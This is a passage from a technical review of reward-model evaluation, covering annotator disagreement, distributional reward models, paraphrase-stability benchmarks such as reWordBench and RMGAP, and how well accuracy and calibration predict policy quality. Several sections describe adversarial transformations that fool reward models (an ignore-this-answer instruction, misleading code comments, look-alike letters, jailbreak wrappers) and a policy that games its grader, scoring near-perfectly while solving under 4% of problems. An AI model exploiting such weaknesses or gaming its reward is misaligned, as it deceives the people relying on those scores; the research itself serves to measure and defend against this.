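The sets also taught the reward models to value different things. Gooding and Mansoor compared scores with experts' ratings of news summaries, using Kendall's rank correlation (1 means the same order, 0 no relation):

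| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| High agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The most accurate reward model was thus much worse than two of the others at recognising summaries that were faithful to their source. When Gooding and Mansoor used the four models to train a small summariser, the spread set again gave the best results and the low-agreement set the worst. They measured this by ROUGE, which counts words and phrases shared with a reference summary, so the results aren't direct evidence of what readers would prefer. It is also less certain that the spread set is better than the random set than that the low-agreement set is worse, because the spread and random sets had similar mixes of agreement,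 as Gooding and Mansoor acknowledge.

Padmakumar and colleagues kept the contested pairs but changed the loss. They had Llama 3 70B judge each training pair ten times and computed

m = |votes for A − 5| / 5,

which is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.4 for a vote of 7 to 3 and 0 for an even split. Training then subtracts m from the margin before calculating the loss, so the reward model needs a bigger lead on pairs where the simulated voters agree. This raised the correlation on prompts with several correct answers from 0.572 to 0.626 and left it practically unchanged on the others. Results for individual datasets varied, with gains on three, losses on two and no change on one, but each had only 25 test pairs. The method also assumes that repeated samples from one language model vary in the same way as a group of people, and Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for this is mixed.

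### Predicting a range of opinions

A more basic limitation is that a single score per answer can't distinguish indifference from disagreement. The right margin between two answers is zero whether everyone finds them equally good or half of the people strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained distributional reward models, which predict a range of scores for each answer.

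Their mean-variance model gives each answer a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, where a large σ stands for divided opinion. The difference between the two answers' scores, r_A − r_B, then has a normal distribution with

mean μ_A − μ_B and variance σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B.

The correlation ρ accounts for an annotator's tendency to judge similar answers alike. The researchers set it during training from the share of annotators who declared a tie. A score difference between −0.5 and 0.5 corresponds to a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 to a slight preference for A, and anything higher to a significant preference for A. Negative differences work the same way for B. Training brings the predicted probabilities of these labels close to the proportions in which annotators chose them.

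For example, if two answers have equal means and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that about 90% of annotators will declare a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts 20% ties, 23% significant preferences for A, 23% for B, and slight preferences for the rest.

For HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict how many annotators will give an answer each rating from 1 to 5. It flags answers likely to receive the extreme ratings.

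The researchers compared the models using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen diverging pair gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They treated a small margin as the sign of disagreement for ordinary reward models. For the mean-variance model, they compared the difference between the means with the standard deviations.

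| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Earlier mean-variance method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Zhang and colleagues' mean-variance model | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Rating classifier | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

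The best distributional model improved on the best ordinary one by about 0.16 in AUROC on each dataset. All the ordinary models scored slightly below 0.5, so searching for contested pairs by looking for small margins would have done slightly worse than picking at random. The improvement does not show up in accuracy. On MultiPref, the mean-variance model and the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels differed by 0.157 in AUROC but by only 0.1 points in accuracy.

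An AUROC of 0.615 or 0.648 is still modest. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because each pair has so few votes that some pairs are mislabeled as contested or agreed by chance.

Zhang and colleagues used the classifier to look for divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model grades answers to real users' requests. Of the 50 prompts it ranked as most divisive, 21 led some models to comply and others to refuse, and the grader favoured the complying answer every time. In six other cases, a model asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and the grader favoured the other answer in five. Like reward models, language model judges tend to pick a winner even when annotators disagree. On MultiPref, a judge did so in 73.8% of diverging pairs, compared with 73.1% of agreed ones. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from such benchmarks, since a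 developer may reasonably choose to refuse or to ask for clarification.

A wide distribution can also mean that the reward model itself doesn't know. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, try to separate this from real disagreement by giving one reward model several scoring heads. Different heads can learn different tastes, such as humour and safety, while each head's σ represents its own uncertainty. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, a head predicts the human choice with probability

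σ( (μ_w − μ_l) / √(1 + (π/8)(σ_w² + σ_l²)) ),

where the σ outside the brackets is the sigmoid function. With a margin of 2 and no uncertainty the prediction is 88%, but with a standard deviation of 3 for each answer it drops to 67%. A second network then weights the heads according to the prompt.

PRISM reached 79.1% accuracy on HelpSteer2, averaged over five qualities such as correctness and verbosity, compared with 76.3% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. On RPR, a dataset in which the preferred answer depends on a stated criterion, PRISM reached 83.2% and the Bradley-Terry model 65.9%. Most of the RPR gain probably comes from information about the criterion, which the Bradley-Terry model did not have in training, since a rival method with the same information reached 82.2%. These comparisons measure accuracy on particular criteria and don't test whether PRISM is better than Zhang and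 colleagues' models at spotting pairs on which annotators disagree.

### Several correct answers: the Ties test

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests a related ability without human votes. Its Ties section has 102 prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", that have several equally correct answers. A reward model should score red and green about the same, and both well above brown.

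The Ties score is a weighted combination of two checks. A reward model passes the first if it scores every correct answer higher than every wrong one. It passes the second if the gap between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer is larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring correct answers. Suppose red, green and violet are correct answers and brown is wrong, and a model scores them 5, 4.5, 4 and 2. The gap between violet and brown is 2 and the correct answers span only 1, so the model passes both checks. If red scored 7 instead, the correct answers would span 3 and the model would fail the second check.

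| Reward model | Ties | Average of all six sections |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit, from Llama 3.1 70B | 90.6 | 80.5 |
| Malik and colleagues' own, from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 88.3 | 76.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, from Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, from Qwen3 4B | 67.4 | 75.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a judge | 67.2 | 75.4 |

The model with the highest average was well behind on Ties, and models with almost the same average differed by 20 points or more on it. Small differences in Ties scores mean little, because *ActiveUltraFeedback* found that the scores vary by about 7 points with the random seed. Training data can have a much larger effect. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on two preference datasets, and the best ones scored 62.4 with the first dataset, 56.0 with the second and 87.6 with both. Ties scores were also less closely related than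 scores on most other sections to the quality of answers chosen by best-of-N, perhaps because none of the tasks used for that comparison required the skill that Ties tests.

Ties does not test calibration in the usual sense, although Malik and colleagues describe it as a test of whether a reward model is "well-calibrated between equivalently valid answers". Multiplying every score by ten would badly distort the predicted probabilities but would not change the result of either check.

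## reWordBench: the same content in different words

Paraphrase stability requires a reward model to give one answer similar scores in two wordings, just as it should give similar scores to two correct answers to the same question. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested leading reward models for this property and found that small changes often reversed which of two answers scored higher. They then trained a more stable reward model, which was less accurate on the original benchmark but selected answers that a language model judge rated higher.

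### Twenty-eight ways to change a preference pair

The benchmark starts from the pairs in RewardBench, which cover chat, a harder set of chat prompts called Chat Hard, safety and reasoning. Wu and colleagues apply 28 transformations to them, in three classes:

- Controlled transformations put the text into a fixed template. In one, the prompt opens with the preferred answer in quotation marks, followed by an instruction to ignore it and then the real request.
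- Naturalistic transformations imitate typos, speech recognition errors and other everyday variation. A paraphrase by Llama 3 70B, for instance, turns "Name two animal species that live in the ocean" into "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea".
- Domain-targeted transformations apply only to code, mathematics or safety prompts. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct solution always has its result in a box and the wrong one always has it under an "Answer" heading. One transformation swaps the two formats.

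A stable reward model should rank the two answers the same way before and after the change:

1[r(x, y_w) > r(x, y_l)] = 1[r(x̃, ỹ_w) > r(x̃, ỹ_l)].

Here y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the rejected one, and tildes mark the transformed texts. Wu and colleagues compare rankings rather than scores because a change such as extra quotation marks might justifiably lower both scores. Rankings are also unaffected by the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores, which may change when the prompt changes.

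reWordBench tested ten models from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024. Seven give each answer a score, and three are language models that read both answers and pick one. The table shows the range of accuracy across all ten for some of the transformations.

| Transformation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Models below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side of every text | 71–95% | 74–95% | 0 |
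| Preferred answer quoted above the prompt | 71–95% | 44–87% | 1 |
| Paraphrase | 75–92% | 65–82% | 0 |
| Letters replaced by look-alikes, such as a Cyrillic "e" | 75–92% | 51–63% | 0 |
| Formats of mathematics results swapped | 55–98% | 53–95% | 0 |
| "Bad" after each line of correct code, "good" after each line of wrong code | 70–99% | 10–63% | 8 |
| The other answer's code added after the final line, where it never runs | 70–99% | 13–81% | 7 |

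Paraphrasing lowered each model's accuracy by 8 to 16 points. The misleading code comments reduced one model's accuracy from 96% to 10%, although comments don't affect what a program does. Even a judge with 70 billion parameters fell from 91% to 8% on safety pairs when the request appeared inside a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a language model comply with harmful requests.

Some of the lost accuracy comes from the machine-made variants rather than the reward models, because some variants change the meaning. Wu and colleagues checked only a small number of them by hand. In one of their examples, repeated translation into Spanish and back turns a sentence about common ocean animals into "Common incidences of sharks, whales and dolphins from the ocean". People might also change their preference after reading that, and the paper has no human votes on the transformed pairs. The variants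 with look-alike letters are clearer evidence of a problem in the reward models, since a reader can't see the difference.

The drop in accuracy is also an imperfect measure of stability, because reversals in opposite directions cancel out. One of the seven scoring models got 70% of the code pairs right originally and 91% when every line of both answers ended in the comment "bad". Its accuracy rose even though it must have reversed its choice on more than a fifth of the pairs.

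The more accurate of the ten models tended to lose slightly more accuracy on paraphrases, with a rank correlation of about 0.4 between original accuracy and the size of the drop. Ten models are too few for a firm conclusion, however, and a model with low accuracy has less to lose. Wu and colleagues also report that the most accurate of the seven scoring models lost its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations. They take this as a sign that the leaderboard may not reflect real quality, but four of the seven started within about a point of one another, so small changes in accuracy could reorder them.

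### A penalty for scoring paraphrases differently

To make a reward model more stable, Wu and colleagues changed its training loss. They used the ratings in HelpSteer2 and had Llama 3 70B paraphrase each answer y into a new version ỹ. With s as the human rating, the loss is the average of

(r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))².

The first term pulls the score towards the human rating, and the second penalises any difference between the scores of the answer and its paraphrase. Suppose people rated an answer 3, and the model scores it 3.2 and its paraphrase 2.7. The first term is 0.04. With α set to 10, as in the main experiments, the second is 2.5, so stability has far more influence than the rating in this example.

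For comparison, they trained a second model on the paraphrases as additional examples with the same ratings. The table shows accuracy on the original pairs, then on the transformed ones, with the drop in brackets.

| Section | Standard training | Paraphrases as extra data | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 (15.3) | 93.0 → 80.8 (12.2) | 90.5 → 82.6 (7.9) |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 54.1 (16.6) | 67.5 → 54.6 (12.9) | 66.4 → 57.7 (8.7) |
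| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 (9.2) | 79.8 → 72.6 (7.2) | 78.9 → 73.1 (5.8) |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 (20.7) | 85.2 → 67.0 (18.2) | 84.9 → 69.1 (15.8) |

The penalty roughly halved the drop in accuracy from original to transformed pairs on Chat Hard, from 16.6 to 8.7 points. Slightly more than half of that reduction came from a 4.2-point fall in accuracy on the original pairs, and the rest came from a 3.6-point rise on the transformed pairs. On Safety, the penalised model was less accurate on both versions, and its drop shrank only because accuracy fell more on the original pairs. A developer who selected reward models by the size of the drop would have chosen the less accurate model for safety prompts.

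Accuracy on the transformed pairs is a better guide, because a reward model has to recognise the better answer despite the new wording. Wu and colleagues use it as their measure of quality. They argue that accuracy on the original pairs may be inflated, since a model that had memorised the benchmark could score 100% on the originals and 0% on the transformed pairs. This worry is reasonable for leaderboard models but less convincing for their own standard model, whose preference training used only HelpSteer2.

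More surprisingly, the benefit extended well beyond paraphrases. On Chat Hard, the drop in accuracy on paraphrases barely changed (6.6 to 6.4 points), while the drop on all other transformations shrank from 17.1 to 8.9 points. When the prompt opened with a quoted answer and an instruction to ignore it, accuracy fell by 57 points without the penalty, 17 with α at 10 and 8 with α at 20. Training on paraphrases seems to have made the reward model less sensitive to surface features in general.

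### Does a more stable reward model select better answers?

Wu and colleagues tested this with best-of-N. They sampled 64 answers from one language model for each of 2,985 RewardBench prompts and 3,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then compared the penalised reward model's highest-scoring answer with the standard one's. They also trained two policies, one on the answers each reward model had selected. Llama 3 70B judged the results, and the penalised model's side came out ahead in every setting, winning up to 59% of comparisons.

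Like the policy experiment with Contrast Instructions, this suggests that consistency can capture something useful that benchmark accuracy misses. The penalised model was less accurate on all four sections of RewardBench, but the responses it chose still won more often.

However, the evidence is weaker than it looks. No people judged the answers, and the judge was the same language model that had written the training paraphrases. Because such judges tend to favour longer answers, Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on pairs of nearly equal length. Answers obtained with the penalised model won 58% and 57% of the best-of-N comparisons and 52% of those between the trained policies. With a second judge, Qwen2.5-72B, the figures were 50%, 54% and 47%. Each figure comes from only 100 to 250 pairs and has an uncertainty of roughly 6 to 10 points, so most are compatible with no difference.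 The comparison also left out the model trained on paraphrases as ordinary extra data, so we can't tell whether any improvement came from the penalty or the additional text.

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2026) presents a later method that searches for variants of an answer that should keep their ranking but get inconsistent scores, then trains the reward model on a small number of them. Robustness improved by 35% to 45% on average, but the quality of answers from best-of-N and from trained policies stayed about the same. This is a good result for a safety measure, but disappointing for anyone who wants to use consistency as a proxy for agreement with human preferences.

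### The same preference in three phrasings

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether a reward model changes its top-ranked answer when the user's need changes, but keeps its ranking when only the phrasing does. It has 1,097 items, each with four answers to one request in clearly different styles. Each answer has a prompt that makes it the best of the four, and each prompt comes in three phrasings. In an item about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise definition for legal documents and another for an explanation that will hold the attention of teenagers at a workshop.

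Ranking consistency is the share of cases in which all three phrasings lead to the same order of the four answers. If π(p) is the ranking for phrasing p, then over M cases

consistency = (1/M) Σ 1[π(p₁) = π(p₂) = π(p₃)].

Four answers have 24 possible orders, so random rankings would agree in only one of 576 cases. A reward model that ignored the prompt would have a consistency of 100%, but its accuracy would be exactly at chance, because a fixed ranking puts the right answer first for one of the four prompts and gets half of the pairwise comparisons right.

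Zhou and Li tested 24 models. The best pairwise accuracy was 69.97% and the best best-of-N accuracy, with four answers to choose from, was 49.27%. They belong to different models:

| Model | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-N accuracy | Ranking consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, from Qwen3 8B | 69.97 | 49.16 | 57.95 |
| Qwen3 235B, ranking all four answers at once | 69.77 | 49.27 | 16.34 |
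| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four at once | 67.83 | 46.75 | 10.08 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, probability of calling an answer good | 66.81 | 43.82 | 34.58 |
| Qwen3 235B, rating each answer from 1 to 10 | 58.08 | 34.61 | 40.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, rating each answer from 1 to 10 | 52.51 | 29.15 | 42.26 |

The more consistent models were not reliably more accurate. The top two have nearly the same accuracy but differ by more than 40 points in consistency, and four of the 24 models were more consistent than the Skywork model but less accurate. Among the language model judges in the table, the order is almost reversed, and the least accurate judge is the most consistent. One pair of related models did fit the proxy idea, since a reward model from the Tulu 3 project beat a DPO-trained policy from the same project on all three measures.

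Some of this pattern may come from the scoring methods. Zhou and Li shuffle the four answers before a judge ranks them, so the order of presentation can change along with the phrasing. Asking for the ranking twice with the same prompt would show how much of the inconsistency is due to wording. Whole-number ratings can instead make a judge look too consistent, because they produce many ties. If a judge rates all four answers 8 under every phrasing, its ranking may well count as consistent, even though each tie counts as an error in pairwise accuracy.

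The benchmark also measures agreement with constructed preferences. Language models wrote the prompts and the answers, and people inspected a random 20% of the items. Zhou and Li didn't train any policies. They required a cosine similarity of at least 0.70 to ensure that two phrasings meant the same thing. Shen and colleagues had used a similar range to find prompts with different answers. The two teams used different embedding models, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a high similarity doesn't establish that two prompts have the same meaning.

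### Taking away the question

A stable score is sometimes a fault. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, studied reward models that estimate whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. Outcome reward models score the whole solution, while process reward models score each step. The researchers removed the question, replaced it with another or changed its numbers, and measured how far the scores moved. Removing the question had the smallest effect, and changing the numbers had the largest, particularly on grade-school problems.

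They then used the scores to select solutions. The table shows the percentage of correct results, averaged over four sets of mathematics problems.

| What the reward model read | Qwen2.5-Math 7B, best of 16, process model | Llama 3.2 1B, best of 8, outcome model | Llama 3.2 1B, best of 8, process model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no selection) | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and solution | 66.5 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
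| Solution only | 66.1 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| Solution with a different question | 65.4 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

Without the question, the reward models still produced 71% to 81% of the improvement. The two Llama columns are more informative than the Qwen column because selection added only about 2 points for the Qwen model, and a difference of 0.4 points could easily be chance.

Xu and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that reward models check whether a solution is coherent and don't really understand the problem. A careful human marker could also rank many solutions without seeing the question, because a worked solution usually repeats the important numbers and an arithmetic slip is visible on its own. The reward models evidently did use the question when they had one, since a wrong question made selection for Llama slightly worse than no selection.

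The stable scores are harder to defend than the stable rankings, because these reward models estimate the probability that a solution is correct for a given question. Without the question, even a flawless calculation might solve the wrong problem, so the estimate should become much less certain. A test that treated small changes in score as a success would have counted this mistake in the models' favor.

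### Pairing stability with sensitivity

A good reward model is invariant to changes that people ignore and sensitive to changes that they care about. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a model that always gives the same score is perfectly invariant and one whose score changes sharply with every added comma is very sensitive. A stability score should therefore be paired with a sensitivity test such as Contrast Instructions, where similar prompts have different answers. Wu and colleagues describe reWordBench as complementary to that kind of test.

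A reward model can grade paraphrases consistently and still miss errors in reasoning. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports that rewording a correct solution barely changes its grade from leading process reward models, so these models would do very well on a test of paraphrase stability. But they often fail to detect reasoning that the researchers have deliberately corrupted. A policy trained on such grades learned to get nearly perfect scores while solving less than 4% of the problems correctly.

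A stricter test would give credit only when a reward model passes both halves on the same item. On RMGAP, for example, an evaluator could count the cases in which the model ranks the right answer first under all three phrasings. A model that ignores the prompt would then score 25% instead of getting a perfect consistency score.

Someone still has to decide which changes people ignore. This is easy for look-alike letters, but not for tone, length or layout. Annotators in Zhang and colleagues' study often disagreed about length and layout, and in RMGAP the right answer can depend on the level of formality. For changes like these, a stability test needs human judgements to show whether a steady score is correct.

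## Ten reward models with flipped labels: which measure predicts policy quality

Developers mostly want reward models for training good policies, so a measure of a reward model should also predict how good the resulting policy will be. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) compared how well ten measures do this. Accuracy and rank correlations did moderately well, while expected calibration error (ECE) did little better than chance. Much of ECE's poor result follows from how the researchers built their reward models and calculated the error.

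### Ninety pairs from ten reward models

Wen and colleagues combined eight public preference datasets, balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers, and kept 112,400 preference pairs. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, randomly reversing a different share of the labels for each. They used the usual Bradley-Terry loss plus a small penalty on the squared scores, which keeps the scores close to zero.

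Each of the ten models then took a turn as the reference reward. Its scores stood in for true human preference, and the other nine models served as imperfect proxies. This gives 10 × 9 = 90 pairs of reference and proxy from only ten rounds of training.

The researchers optimised a policy for each reward model in two ways, again starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct. For best-of-N, they sampled 1,280 answers to each of 2,733 RewardBench prompts and scored every answer with all ten reward models, about 35 million scores in total. For reinforcement learning, they used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) with no penalty on drift.

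They measured the outcome by the normalised drop ratio (NDR). If J*(π) is the average score that the reference gives to a policy's answers, then

NDR = (J*(policy optimised for the proxy) − J*(starting policy)) / (J*(policy optimised for the reference) − J*(starting policy)).

Suppose the starting policy scores 1.0 and a policy optimised directly for the reference scores 3.0. If the policy optimised for the proxy scores 2.5, the NDR is 0.75, meaning it gained three-quarters as much as the policy optimised for the reference. If it scores 0.8, the NDR is −0.1 because optimisation made the policy worse. A higher NDR means a better policy, despite the word "drop" in the name.

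Accuracy here means the share of RewardBench's answer pairs that the proxy ranks in the same order as the reference, regardless of the human label.

### What accuracy predicts

Accuracy and NDR rose together, more clearly for best-of-N than for PPO:

| Measure of association | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.752 | 0.640 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.656 | 0.465 |
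| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.633 | 0.517 |

The last row shows how well a developer would do by choosing the most accurate proxy. For each reference, the researchers took the most accurate of the nine proxies and ranked its policy among the nine policies. A first place counts 1, a second place 1/2, a third place 1/3 and so on, and the mean reciprocal rank is the average over references. Picking a proxy at random would give about 0.31. An average of 0.633 over ten references means the most accurate proxy produced the best policy in at most five cases, and for PPO it did so in at most four.

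Wen and colleagues stress that proxies of similar accuracy often led to very different NDRs. Some of this is built into the design. Two models agree on the same share of pairs whichever one serves as the proxy, so the 90 combinations have at most 45 different accuracies. The NDR can change when the models swap roles, because one may be a good guide to the other's preferences but not the reverse.

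The correlation also depends on the prompts used to measure accuracy. For best-of-N on mathematics prompts, accuracy on mathematics had a Spearman correlation of 0.610 with the outcome, while the correlations for accuracy on other kinds of prompt were only 0.24 to 0.34. In PPO, the correlation was only 0.145 even for accuracy on mathematics. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt influence one another during PPO because one policy learns from all of them.

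### More answers to each prompt

To see whether other measures would do better, the researchers sampled five answers per prompt and had the reference rank them. Five answers form ten pairs, so accuracy has more comparisons to work with, and correlations within each prompt become possible. The table shows how closely each measure tracked the NDR, with standard deviations over 64 samples of answers:

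| Measure | Best-of-N, Spearman | PPO, Spearman | Best-of-N, reciprocal rank | PPO, reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two answers per prompt | 0.635 ± 0.039 | 0.642 ± 0.047 | 0.586 | 0.567 |
| Accuracy, five answers | 0.656 ± 0.015 | 0.671 ± 0.018 | 0.648 | 0.554 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.664 ± 0.015 | 0.680 ± 0.019 | 0.664 | 0.552 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.663 ± 0.012 | 0.685 ± 0.016 | 0.657 | 0.545 |
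| Chatterjee's ξ | 0.677 ± 0.026 | 0.688 ± 0.026 | 0.649 | 0.583 |
| ECE | 0.173 ± 0.016 | 0.063 ± 0.014 | 0.364 | 0.382 |

Apart from ECE, the measures are practically tied. Going from two answers per prompt to five raised accuracy's correlation by only 0.02 to 0.03 but more than halved the standard deviation, so the result depends less on which answers are in the test. The advantage mostly remained when the researchers held the total number of answers constant by using fewer prompts.

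Chatterjee's ξ, a rank correlation from 2020, predicted policy quality slightly better than the other measures, but using it alone would be risky. To calculate it, you sort the answers by the reference's scores and add up the absolute differences between neighbouring answers' ranks under the proxy. With five answers, a perfect ranking and an exactly reversed one both give four differences of 1, so they get the same ξ. This does little harm when every proxy is better than chance, but ξ can't detect a reward model that has learned the opposite of what people want.

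The source of the answers matters at least as much as their number. RewardBench's original pairs, with two answers per prompt from a variety of models, gave a correlation of 0.753 for best-of-N, higher than any measure based on five sampled answers. Of the four models tried as a source of sampled answers, the policy's own starting model gave the highest correlation for PPO (0.648) but the lowest for best-of-N (0.644). The quality of the answers had a clearer effect. The most informative pairs for best-of-N compared a middling answer with a poor one, while those for PPO compared a very good answer with a middling one.

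Ranking five answers also takes more work than comparing two. The researchers therefore fixed the number of comparisons and simulated annotators who make mistakes, choosing the better answer about 88% of the time when it leads by one point. More answers per prompt still helped best-of-N, but did not consistently help PPO.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, likewise recommend using several comparisons per prompt, taking answers from a variety of models, and keeping the preferred and rejected answers as similar as possible except in correctness. But they found that a test designed to track overoptimisation extremely closely became worse at predicting some kinds of downstream performance.

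### Goodhart's law with normal noise

Wen and colleagues used a simple version of Goodhart's law to work out what accuracy should predict. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy score r is the reference score r* plus independent noise z:

r = r* + z.

Choosing the highest proxy score also favours high noise, so the chosen answer is usually worse than its score suggests.

If r* and z are normally distributed around zero with variances σ_r² and σ², an answer with proxy score c has an expected reference score of d · c, where

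d = σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ²).

Wen and colleagues call d the degree of overoptimisation, although here too a higher value is better, since d is the share of the proxy's apparent gain that is real. The noise also determines accuracy, because the proxy ranks a pair wrongly when the difference in noise outweighs the difference in reference scores. The researchers solved the resulting integral numerically, but it has a short exact form:

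accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d) / π.

For best-of-N, the same assumptions imply an NDR of √d. The proxy's winner has a lower reference score than the reference's own winner by that factor.

| Accuracy | Noise (σ / σ_r) | Share of apparent gain that is real (d) | NDR for best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.1 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 80% | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
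| 90% | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

In the experiment, many pairs of models were near the predicted line, but some were far from it. If every pair had been near the line, a developer would need to know only the models' accuracy.

When the reference was the model trained on unaltered labels, its scores for the chosen answers hardly ever fell as optimisation went on. When the reference was the model trained with 15% of labels reversed, its scores rose and then clearly declined for nearly all the proxies. The proxies' accuracy was about 70% to 80% in both cases. Wen and colleagues conclude that other forms of Goodhart's law must be involved, and that accuracy does not capture some variable that affects optimisation.

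Normal, independent noise cannot produce such a decline, because it implies that a higher proxy score always means a higher expected reference score, however weak the connection. At least one of these assumptions must therefore be wrong. The noise could have heavy tails, with extreme errors much more common than in a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model, even with a penalty for drifting from that model. However, the reward models measured in the paper seemed to have light tails, so heavy tails may not explain the decline here.

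Errors that depend on the kind of answer seem more likely. If the proxies all reward some feature that the reference penalizes, selecting harder for that feature will lower the reference's scores. Nearly all the proxies declined against the same reference, which suggests that the reference was the outlier. It was trained on partly reversed labels, and people might well have agreed with the proxies' scores instead.

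### Accuracy outside the experiment

Wen and colleagues' reward models differ only in the share of reversed labels. This makes policy quality fairly easy to predict from accuracy, because more noise should lower both. Public reward models also differ in their training data, size and the language models they started from.

Accuracy still predicted best-of-N performance well under these conditions. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks, which included mathematics, coding and factual questions. A model's average result across the benchmarks had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with its RewardBench 2 score.

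Accuracy predicted policy quality far less well in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 of these reward models to train policies with PPO. Low scores on RewardBench 2 identified the weak reward models, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some top-scoring models barely improved the policy because they came from a different family of language models than the policy or had been trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues advise developers to use the recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than the model itself.

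In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic about accuracy, but they compared only four reward models in PPO. On a cleaned version of Anthropic's mixed test set, more accurate reward models produced higher-scoring policies. But on the helpfulness prompts, a reward model with 71.4% accuracy led to a better policy than one with 79.5%.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, offer an explanation of why accuracy is a weak measure in reinforcement learning. The algorithms they study make an answer more likely if it scores above the policy's current average for the prompt, and less likely if it scores below. Suppose the average is 2, and a reward model gives the better of two answers 0.5 and the worse one 1. This ranking lowers the model's accuracy, but it does little harm because training will generally make both answers less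 likely. The error can even help if the better answer is only mediocre, because a policy that often produces mediocre answers can settle on them and take a very long time to find excellent ones.

Their "harm-aware" accuracy therefore ignores ranking errors when every rejected answer scores below the policy's average. They tested it with 13 reward models and four starting policies, using another reward model as the reference. It usually predicted the gain in reference reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the Spearman correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. Wen and colleagues' 0.610 for PPO looks high by comparison, probably because their ten models are so alike.

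### Why ECE did so badly

ECE had a correlation of 0.173 with the NDR for best-of-N and 0.063 for PPO. Picking reward models by ECE would have given a mean reciprocal rank of 0.364 or 0.382, only slightly above the 0.31 expected from a random choice. Thies and colleagues, by contrast, found that public reward models with a low ECE tended to be accurate.

Wen and colleagues write in their appendix that they sorted pairs into bins by score margin, but they do not give the number of bins. Binning by margin appears to be the same as binning by confidence in the higher-scored answer, so it avoids the mistake of always entering the preferred answer first.

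The definition of accuracy causes a different problem. Accuracy is agreement with the reference's ranking, and the reference always ranks a pair the same way, even when it scores one answer only 0.01 points higher. A perfect copy of the reference would therefore be right on 100% of pairs in every bin, but its Bradley-Terry probabilities would be lower than that. If they averaged 80%, its ECE would be 0.20. A worse proxy that was 80% confident and right on 80% of pairs would have an ECE of zero. Since the perfect copy also has an NDR of 1, a low ECE on this test doesn't identify the best possible proxy.

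Reversing labels lowers a reward model's confidence as well as its accuracy, as in the UltraFeedback experiment. The gap between the two can therefore widen, narrow or stay the same, so ECE is a poor guide to how many labels the researchers reversed, which was the only deliberate difference in quality among these models.

Calibration was also unlikely to matter much under either optimisation method, because the scale of the scores doesn't affect best-of-N and matters less in PPO without a penalty on drift. Scores that are too large on some prompts and too small on others could still affect how much the policy learns from each, but ECE averages over all prompts, so it can't identify which ones are miscalibrated.

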